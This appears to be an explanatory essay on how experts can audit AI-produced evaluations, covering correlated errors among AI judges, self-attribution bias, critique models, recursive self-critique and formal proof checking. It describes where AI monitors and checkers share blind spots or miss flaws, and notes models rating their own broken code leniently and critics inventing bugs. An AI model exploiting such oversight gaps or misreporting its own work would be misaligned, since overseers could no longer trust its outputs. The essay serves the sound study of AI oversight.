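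A more capable assistant doesn't necessarily solve this. Zhou and colleagues found that, on problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems also judged solutions better. On hard math problems, though, judging accuracy leveled off at around 65% as ability increased, on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally, so guessing scores 50%. Today's strongest models can solve many problems that were hard for these judges, but the systems they would audit have also improved, and stronger systems make errors that are harder to catch.

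High scores on older tests can also be misleading. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) favors newer competition problems because many older ones have been public for years, so a judge may remember the solution instead of checking the reasoning. It also notes that longer solutions have more places where a subtle error could go unnoticed, which is relevant to a root answer that depends on 155 other nodes.

All this evidence comes from problems with definite answers, and an assistant that does well on those could still be bad at weighing a drug's benefits against its risks. Testing it at the level where the expert plans to use it would avoid relying on easier questions, but the expert time needed rises steeply with the level. The table shows how much experts could check in 1,000 hours at each level if every leaf and every step took fifteen minutes and they could judge all the steps unaided.

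| Level | Time to verify one node fully | Nodes verified in 1,000 hours | Highest flaw rate consistent with no flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 15 minutes | 4,000 | 0.07% |
| Just above the leaves | 1.5 hours | 666 | 0.4% |
| Just below the root | 7.75 hours | 129 | 2.3% |
| Root | 39 hours | 25 | 11% |

Testing an assistant requires flawed answers as well as sound ones. If one root answer in ten were flawed, the 25 fully verified roots would contain only two or three flaws, far too few to estimate how often the assistant misses them.

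## How independent is a separately trained assistant?

Experts can rarely verify enough high nodes to learn how often an assistant misses flaws there, but they can choose an assistant that is less likely to share the audited system's errors. The options, from closest to the audited system to most distant, are the system itself in the conversation where it gave its answer, the same model in a new conversation, another model from the same family, a model from another developer, and a model trained on different data. Errors become only slightly less alike with distance, and two leading models from rival companies can share more errors than two models from the same company.

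### The same model, in the same conversation or a new one

The easiest way to check an answer is to ask a follow-up question in the conversation that produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this makes models too lenient. They had ten models write code or take actions with software tools, then rate the result for correctness or risk, either in the same conversation or in a new one with the same work pasted in. Models tended to rate their work more favorably in the original conversation, which the researchers call *self-attribution bias*.

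In one experiment, software tests had already established which code worked. When a model rated its own code in a new conversation, it scored working code above broken code 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated the code in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote the code and the rating in a single response. The bias mostly raised the ratings of broken code, which a reviewer needs to catch.

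Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias came from the answer's position in the conversation, and letting the model reason more didn't consistently reduce it.

The bias was also much weaker when models rated code that another model had written. In the experiment with software tests, ratings of such code were right 99% of the time, even when the researchers presented it as the rating model's own earlier turn. So an expert who tests an assistant on planted flaws may see no bias, even though the assistant would rate its own answers too leniently.

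Pasting the node into a new conversation avoids most of the problem and takes almost no effort, but it doesn't change what the model has learned. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews of 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Claude's F1 score was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude had planted the errors in separate sessions, which may be why reviewing in the original one did so little harm.

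### Relatives and rivals

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared checks by the model that gave the answers, by other models in its family and by models from other families. They used 37 models and nine sets of problems. Their main measure, *verifier gain*, is the accuracy of the answers that the checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and its accepted answers are right 75% of the time, the gain is 15 percentage points. An auditor likewise wants to know how much a pass raises the chance that an answer is right.

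Checking brought the smallest gains when models checked their own answers, slightly larger gains when they checked other models in their family, and the largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. Across families, the more a checker's solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted.

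Some of the difference has a harmless explanation. The stronger Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already checked their own work in 96% and 73% of their answers, so a second look by the same model had less left to find. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 also count as two families, although they come from the same company. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it, and many questions about a drug are factual.

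A checker from another developer doesn't always do better than a model checking its own work. How subtle the errors are can matter more than which model made them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models find errors in difficult mathematics, GPT-5 caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions than in its own.

To compare models fairly, researchers need to allow for accuracy, because two models that are usually right will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this with a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

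CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models that have the same accuracies and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 if the two models agree only as often as such independent models would, and rises toward 1 as their answers become more alike.

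Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly and assign 100% probability to every answer they give. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered exam questions correctly. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B was the more accurate of the two on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. After controlling for accuracy, every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

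This can happen without favoritism, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own judgment and will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The effect on an audit is the same with or without favoritism.

The researchers also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture, the basic design of the network, might not reverse it.

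*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the public leaderboard HELM, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

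They then estimated how much of this agreement was associated with each feature of the models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13.5 points more of their shared errors than two average models.

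Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key rather than bad reasoning. When the key is wrong, good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The more accurate the models are, the larger the share of their apparent errors that could come from the key. Even so, choosing a leading model from another company as the assistant removes one source of shared errors but leaves a larger one.

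### Nine judges and two effective votes

An expert might try to solve the problem by consulting several models. Kohli (2026) tested this approach in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it.

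For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which would be 0 if the errors were unrelated and 1 if both judges failed on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into *effective votes*, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information as the panel. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *r*,

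effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine judges, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. If the average correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% by voting. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. An expert who treated the judges as independent would have expected almost no errors when they all agreed.

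Pairs of judges from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different families, with the highest, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven provided just 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

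Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the judges may sometimes have shared a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. They provided 1.99 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two AI responses.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 items from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how hard a group of small open-weight models found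 the items barely changed the correlation among leading models.

### Programs written separately

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them produce. This works well if different versions rarely fail on the same input.

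*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with a trusted version's.

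Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the mistakes in the code appeared in two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every shared mistake appeared in programs from both universities. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch individual slips but miss common misconceptions.

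Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three languages. By Shape of Code's calculation, if the programs had failed independently, there would have been 6 joint failures in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust. The actual numbers of joint failures were 426, 424 and 424, respectively.

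Every version in both experiments came from the same specification, which could have led different programmers to the same mistake. Knight and Leveson doubt this happened in their own experiment, because they had used an earlier project to remove ambiguities from the specification. Shared inputs can cause a similar problem in an audit. If the assistant and the audited system read the same subanswers, and one subanswer leaves out two cases of liver failure, both systems may reach the same wrong conclusion even if their training had nothing in common.

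### Why a correlated assistant can still help an audit

Two assistants whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 provide 2/(1 + 0.391), or 1.44, effective votes. This figure can understate the second assistant's value to an audit, because the formula is about voting, where a judge that is right can lose to several that are wrong. An audit needs only one assistant to find the flaw, provided the expert can confirm it. If one assistant out of nine notices that a twelve-week trial can't support a claim about years of use, the other eight approvals shouldn't matter to the expert.

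Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a node has a 10% chance of a flaw, and that each assistant misses 20% of flaws and wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers. Both assistants would miss 4% of flaws if their misses were independent, but they miss 10.3% with a correlation of 0.391. If their false alarms are equally correlated, the chance of a flaw is 1.2% after both pass the node, compared with 2.3% after a pass from one assistant and 0.5% after passes from two independent ones. The second assistant therefore roughly halves the risk, but raises the share of sound answers that get at least one false alarm from 5% to about 8%.

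This calculation leaves out the more important correlation, the one between an assistant and the audited system. If both err on a share *q* of questions and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the chance that the assistant errs where the audited system has erred is

q + r(1 − q)

For models that rarely err, this is close to *r*. With the figures for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it comes to about 60%, so an assistant like these would miss about that share of another leading model's errors if it only answered each question and compared the answers.

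A less capable assistant could be more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. In the table, the audited system is a leading model and the assistant is another model. Their accuracies are RewardBench averages, 89% for six leading models and 66% for five open-weight ones. The last row shows a hypothetical leading model with unrelated errors.

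| Assistant | Wrong answers it accepts | Right answers it rejects | Chance of an error after a pass (11% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (r = 0.44) | 50% | 6% | 6.2% |
| A small open-weight model (r = 0.07) | 43% | 33% | 7.4% |
| A leading model with unrelated errors | 11% | 11% | 1.5% |

The open-weight model accepts slightly fewer wrong answers, but only because it disagrees with the leading model so often. About 82% of its objections would be false, and its approval would be slightly weaker evidence that an answer is correct. A low correlation isn't enough to make a good assistant if the assistant is often wrong.

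In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability, though, because the mixed pair didn't find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than Claude. The mixed pair also happened to be among the best combinations of runs, and the errors found were counted by an automated matching program whose results nobody checked by hand.

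Which setup did best also depended on the kind of work. On technical tutorials, all six setups with another company's model scored higher than all four with Claude, but on code, Claude in a new session did best. Song didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that an expert shouldn't expect one assistant to be best at every node.

These correlations come from benchmark questions, planted errors or programs with a known correct output, and none come from a high-level audit. Errors at the root of the drug evaluation could be less alike, because a long judgment can go wrong in many more ways than a question with three wrong options. They could also be more alike if models have learned the same conventions about how much evidence is enough to recommend a drug.

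### Choosing a more independent assistant

An expert can measure which errors an assistant shares with the audited system rather than infer its independence from company names. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating judges' accuracy and shared errors from a small set of trusted answers. The expert could use already verified nodes as the trusted answers to compare several candidate assistants.

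A single correlation can be misleading. In a controlled experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that a subgroup of judges failed together on more items. The majority's decisions became less reliable, but the correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared more independent. Examining which flaws each assistant missed would be more informative than measuring only how often the assistants agree.

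Experts can also give the assistant different information. If the assistant reads the trial data and lists its own subquestions before seeing the audited system's, an omission in the subanswers is less likely to mislead it. But withholding information doesn't always help. When Song gave reviewers only the finished work and not the original request, their scores changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 percentage points, and Song didn't test whether the gains were more than chance.

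Adding people may bring more independence than adding models. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine AI judges. The estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it can't reveal groups that share a particular bias. Experts with the same medical training might well form such a group.

Changing the assistant's training is the most direct approach, but researchers know little about how well it works. Small changes clearly aren't enough. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in fine-tuning, compared with an average of 0.24 between different small models. Even a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative to language models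 for grading work against written criteria. Language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, though some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders or unwritten conventions.

None of these studies compares models trained on deliberately separate data. According to Goel and colleagues, making a model less similar to others without making it less capable is an open problem. For the drug report, a developer could train an assistant on long-term patient records instead of medical textbooks, so that it might learn that liver injury can appear after twelve weeks. But the assistant would probably still need to learn from much of the same public text as the audited system to be able to read a 300-page report.

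## What kinds of AI help can an expert check without trusting the helper?

Even a separately trained assistant may share the audited system's errors, so it makes sense to ask for help that comes with evidence and is useful no matter who gives it. The expert can check a *verdict*, such as "the safety answer is sound", only by auditing the node again. Suppose the drug report recommends 2 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the trials tested doses of up to 180 mg. An assistant could offer any of the following.

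| Kind of help | Example | How the expert checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The safety answer is sound. | Audit the node again |
| Located flaw | The safety answer covers years of use, but the longest trial ran for twelve weeks. | Look up the length of the trials |
| Quotation | The appendix to one trial lists two cases of liver failure. | Open the appendix |
| Counterexample | A patient who weighs 100 kg would get 200 mg, more than any trial tested. | Multiply 2 by 100 |
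| Formal proof | No patient who weighs 90 kg or less would get more than 180 mg. | Run a proof checker |

### Found flaws and silence

Once the expert has opened the appendix and seen the two cases of liver failure, the flaw is real no matter who pointed it out, even if the page number came from a copy of the audited system or from an assistant that usually misleads people. But if the assistant reports nothing, the expert has nothing to open, and how far to trust that result depends on the assistant's ability and willingness to find flaws.

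An expert can check a reported flaw by looking in one place, but checking a claim that there are no flaws means looking everywhere one could be. For example, an expert can confirm that an appendix lists a case of liver failure by reading one page, but would have to read every trial's report to confirm that none of them lists a case.

In the earlier example of 1,000 nodes, 100 answers have flaws, and half of those flaws lie in the shared blind spot. The assistant catches 40 flaws and wrongly objects to 45 sound answers, so only 47% of its objections are right. If it also shows where each supposed flaw is, and the expert can tell real flaws from false alarms, every objection the expert upholds is right. But the assistant still misses 60 flaws, so the chance that a passed answer is flawed only falls from 6.6% to 6.3%.

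The expert also has to be able to confirm the flaw. A cardiologist who can't follow the statistical correction for dropouts can't judge an objection to it, unless the assistant can reduce the objection to something simpler, such as a miscopied number. A genuine quotation can still mislead if the next sentence in the trial report qualifies it. An assistant could also report ten trivial flaws and leave out the serious one, and the expert might mistake the long list for a thorough search.

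### Critiques of AI answers

Research on this kind of help largely began with Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to summarize one aspect of a short text and to write critiques of such summaries. One critique was that a summary describing a story's setting as a medieval kingdom should mention that the setting is a video game. Anyone can confirm this by reading to the end of the passage, where the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve".

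People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. They also found the intended flaws 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to be misleading.

For every ten flaws that unaided readers found, assisted readers reported about fifteen, of which about ten came directly from the model and only five were their own. The model may have listed the obvious flaws first. But readers may also have searched less carefully once they had a list. That would be a problem in an audit, because the expert's own search is the only protection against flaws the assistant misses.

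The models learned to summarize and critique in the same training, so that the critic would detect any mistake the summarizer could. As a result, the two were also likely to share misunderstandings. Larger models were generally better at critiquing their own answers, even though the flaws in those answers were harder to find.

Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to detect that an answer was flawed with its ability to describe the flaw. They found no clear sign that the second ability catches up with the first as models grow. This implies that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into a critique. An expert could therefore ask for both a critique and an estimate of the chance that the answer is flawed. The expert can't check a high estimate that comes without a convincing critique, but it is a reason to look at the node more closely.

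McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended the approach to code. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on specific lines. To test it, they paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

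CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, but didn't catch every false claim. Compared with people working alone, they wrote more complete reviews but included more invented bugs, though fewer than CriticGPT did on its own.

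The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and some reviewers may have deferred to it. But it suggests that a critic can direct people to answers that deserve another look.

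These results apply mainly to flaws with a definite location. McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code, and they note that real bugs can span many lines and be hard to pinpoint or explain. They also warn that people may struggle to confirm a critique that makes obscure claims. Both problems are likely to be worse near the root of an evaluation tree. For example, if the audited system has given slightly too much weight to each of four reassuring subanswers, an assistant can't quote a single sentence that contains the flaw.

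### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to judge, an expert could ask for a critique of the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that each level is easier to judge than the one before. For example, an objection to a long mathematical proof may be easier to check than the proof itself, because the objection picks out the step that matters.

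They first tested this with people only. Their 32 participants worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions. Some answered the questions directly. Others saw two of these answers with their reasoning, then wrote a critique and their own answer. A third group also saw two critiques and gave a final answer. On high-school math, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then 91%, and reached 94% with another level. On English reading, it rose from 49% to 58%, 61% and finally 67%.

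People at the later levels could draw on more work by others, which would help even if critiques were no easier to judge. Wen and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each level with a majority vote among people at the level below, using about the same total effort. In this comparison, judging critiques beat judging answers by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, or one question in 64. The extra level had a somewhat larger advantage of 2.6 points in math and 4.2 in English.

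The researchers then replaced everyone except the final judge with an AI model, either a small or a large version of Qwen2.5. The questions were too hard for most participants. The table shows how often people answered correctly after seeing different kinds of AI output.

| Test and model | No AI output | The AI's answers | Its critiques | Its critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, small model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
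| Math, large model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, small model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, large model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques helped in three of the four cases, but adding another level, critiques of those critiques, helped in only one. People who read the critiques of critiques were at most 4 points more accurate than the critiques of critiques themselves, and in one case slightly less accurate. When AI models did the judging, the best number of levels depended on how capable the judge was compared with the model it supervised.

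The test also left out the cases that matter most for an audit, because Wen and colleagues removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. The model's answers varied on the remaining questions, so a judge who saw two answers would often see them disagree. But an AI with a shared blind spot gives the same wrong answer every time, and its critiques may never mention the mistake.

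### A proof that nobody could read

An expert can check a flaw that the helper reports, but usually can't conclude from the helper's silence that there are no flaws. A formal proof is an exception because it can show that something is absent. If a proof checker accepts every step, the conclusion follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how.

A demanding test of this came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for formal proofs. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier,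 2026) reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument and that a version in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 pages.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do this without understanding the argument, by checking four things.

1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It takes up only a couple of lines, though it relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.
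2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people built the whole library and got the same proof file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Someone could redefine a term so that an easier theorem looks like the Riemann hypothesis. To rule this out, the community put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two tools confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge's library proved.
4. **Every step is valid.** Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. They worked from an exported copy that contained no running code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them.

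Checking the proof was fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on a large computer, and another, con-leche, took just over three. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate set of checks with the same result. By November 26, six checkers had also accepted a rewritten proof of only about 76,000 lines.

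Claude helped with the checking as well as the proof. Press reports noted that it had written the checker con-leche, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, had said the month before the proof appeared. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) wrote that Claude produced both the program and a proof of its consistency, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Breitner then used AI to translate con-leche into a different programming language, creating another checker, con-ron. Sutherland and Rubinstein also ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

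The certification does not depend on con-leche or con-ron, even though the process looks like an AI auditing itself. Lean's official checker, its *kernel*, accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, which a different developer wrote in a different language. The tool comparator had confirmed the statement without con-leche's help. Sutherland and Rubinstein published their logs or scripts, so anyone who suspects that Claude Code misreported a result can repeat the run.

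People also don't have to take Claude's word that con-leche is sound, because the official kernel checked its consistency proof. That proof shows that con-leche can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent and the software that runs con-leche works correctly. Con-leche still isn't fully independent of the official kernel, because a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty consistency proof through.

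Using several checkers works for the same reason as using several assistants, and it has the same weakness. The hope is that a bug in one checker won't be in another (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). In July 2026, both the official kernel and an outdated version of nanoda accepted an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of a different conjecture. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura 2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs, both since fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied that part of the design.

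Independent checkers can catch errors that a kernel misses. Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on proof assistants, knew of no such case when he wrote Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), and he concluded that independent checkers had achieved little. Two days later, de Moura reported that a new AI-assisted search had found more mistakes in the official kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. The con-leche consistency proof goes further by ruling out a whole class of programming mistakes.

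### What the formal statement means

Lean can establish that a formal statement has a proof, but no checker can establish that the statement means what people intend. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains this limit for Lean and lists human error in the statement among the risks that remain even after its strictest procedure. The guide also recommends treating AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious.

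Mistakes of this kind are easy to make. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide that set out the four checks a week before Alpöge's announcement, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is to state it for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would soon be noticed. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

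According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, anyone can write a complicated Lean statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" even if it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. If a statement isn't already in Mathlib, an expert has to confirm that it matches the mathematical claim.

Checking the definitions behind a formal proof can take a lot of work. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena reports that nobody was known to claim they had checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement was right was that the AI had proved it. This is somewhat reassuring because a garbled version would probably be false.

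The formal proof may also cover less than the paper that comes with it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 had main results accompanied by Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code proved only one of its corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the main result.

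An auditor could make the same mistake with the drug report. If an assistant provides a formal proof that "the dose is safe", the expert needs to read how the proof defines "safe". "Safe" might mean only that the dose never exceeds 180 mg.

### Proofs about software

Formal proofs can also cover software people use every day, as long as someone can state precisely what should be true of it. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic and Theorem, 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs started from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. Claude's proofs cover every input up to a certain size, not just the ones a fuzz test tries.

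According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that 239 test programs will not crash, misuse memory or fail one of their built-in checks, but only for inputs under 64 MB and on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never call.

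The no-crash proofs also don't show that a library does its job correctly, since a program can return the wrong answer without crashing. If a written specification exists, a proof can show that the program follows it. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, follows its published standard. According to the article, the no-crash proofs total about 180 million lines, far more than anyone could read.

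The rule that matters is often unwritten. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with *logic bugs*, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. For example, a program might run without crashing but let one customer see another's bills. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. An AI can still point one out for a person to confirm, but a proof that the program never crashes doesn't show that it is free of logic bugs.

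Most flaws at a high node of the drug evaluation are more like logic bugs than crashes, because there is no written rule for weighing fewer deaths against more liver injuries.

### How much of the drug evaluation could work this way?

Checkable help would save the most time at the leaves. Suppose 100 of the 125 leaves are about something the trials contain, such as the share of patients with raised liver enzymes, and 25 are about something missing from them, such as reports of liver failure. For the first 100, the assistant can give a page number, so the expert might confirm each answer in three minutes instead of fifteen. The other 25 would still take at least fifteen minutes each, because the expert has to search for what the assistant may have missed. The total would fall from about 31 hours to about 11.

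The page numbers could even come from the audited system, since a wrong one would be obvious. But an answer can match the cited page and still be wrong. For example, a table may give 14 patients out of 412 while a later correction gives 19, and an assistant that overlooked the correction won't mention it.

At the 31 higher nodes, a program could do some of the simpler steps. If every subanswer gives the length of treatment in a fixed format, a short script can flag any answer about years of use that is based on twelve weeks of data. Similar scripts could compare doses, age groups and totals. The expert has to choose the rules, but can then apply them to every node without trusting an assistant, provided the entries are accurate.

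Other steps become checkable only after someone has made the difficult judgment. Suppose the drug prevents 15 deaths and causes 4 cases of liver failure per 1,000 patients. If one case of liver failure counts as much as *w* deaths, the benefit exceeds the harm when 15 − 4*w* > 0, or *w* < 3.75. A computer can confirm this instantly, but it can't determine what *w* should be, whether the trials were long enough to find all the cases of liver failure, or whether other harms belong in the formula.

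Writing the judgment out like this is still useful because it shows the expert what the answer depends on. Few doctors would count one case of liver failure as worse than almost four deaths, so the exact value of *w* matters little here. But if the true number of liver failures were 20 per 1,000, *w* would have to be below 0.75 for the recommendation to hold, and reasonable experts could disagree about that. The expert would then know that the length of the trials matters more to this recommendation than the choice of *w*, and could spend the remaining time examining trial length.

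An assistant can also point out omissions at the root. If it suggests that the evaluation should have asked about interactions with other heart drugs, the cardiologist can check that none of the five subquestions covers interactions and judge from experience whether that matters. This works even if the suggestion comes from the audited system. But neither the assistant nor a proof checker can show that the list of subquestions is now complete.
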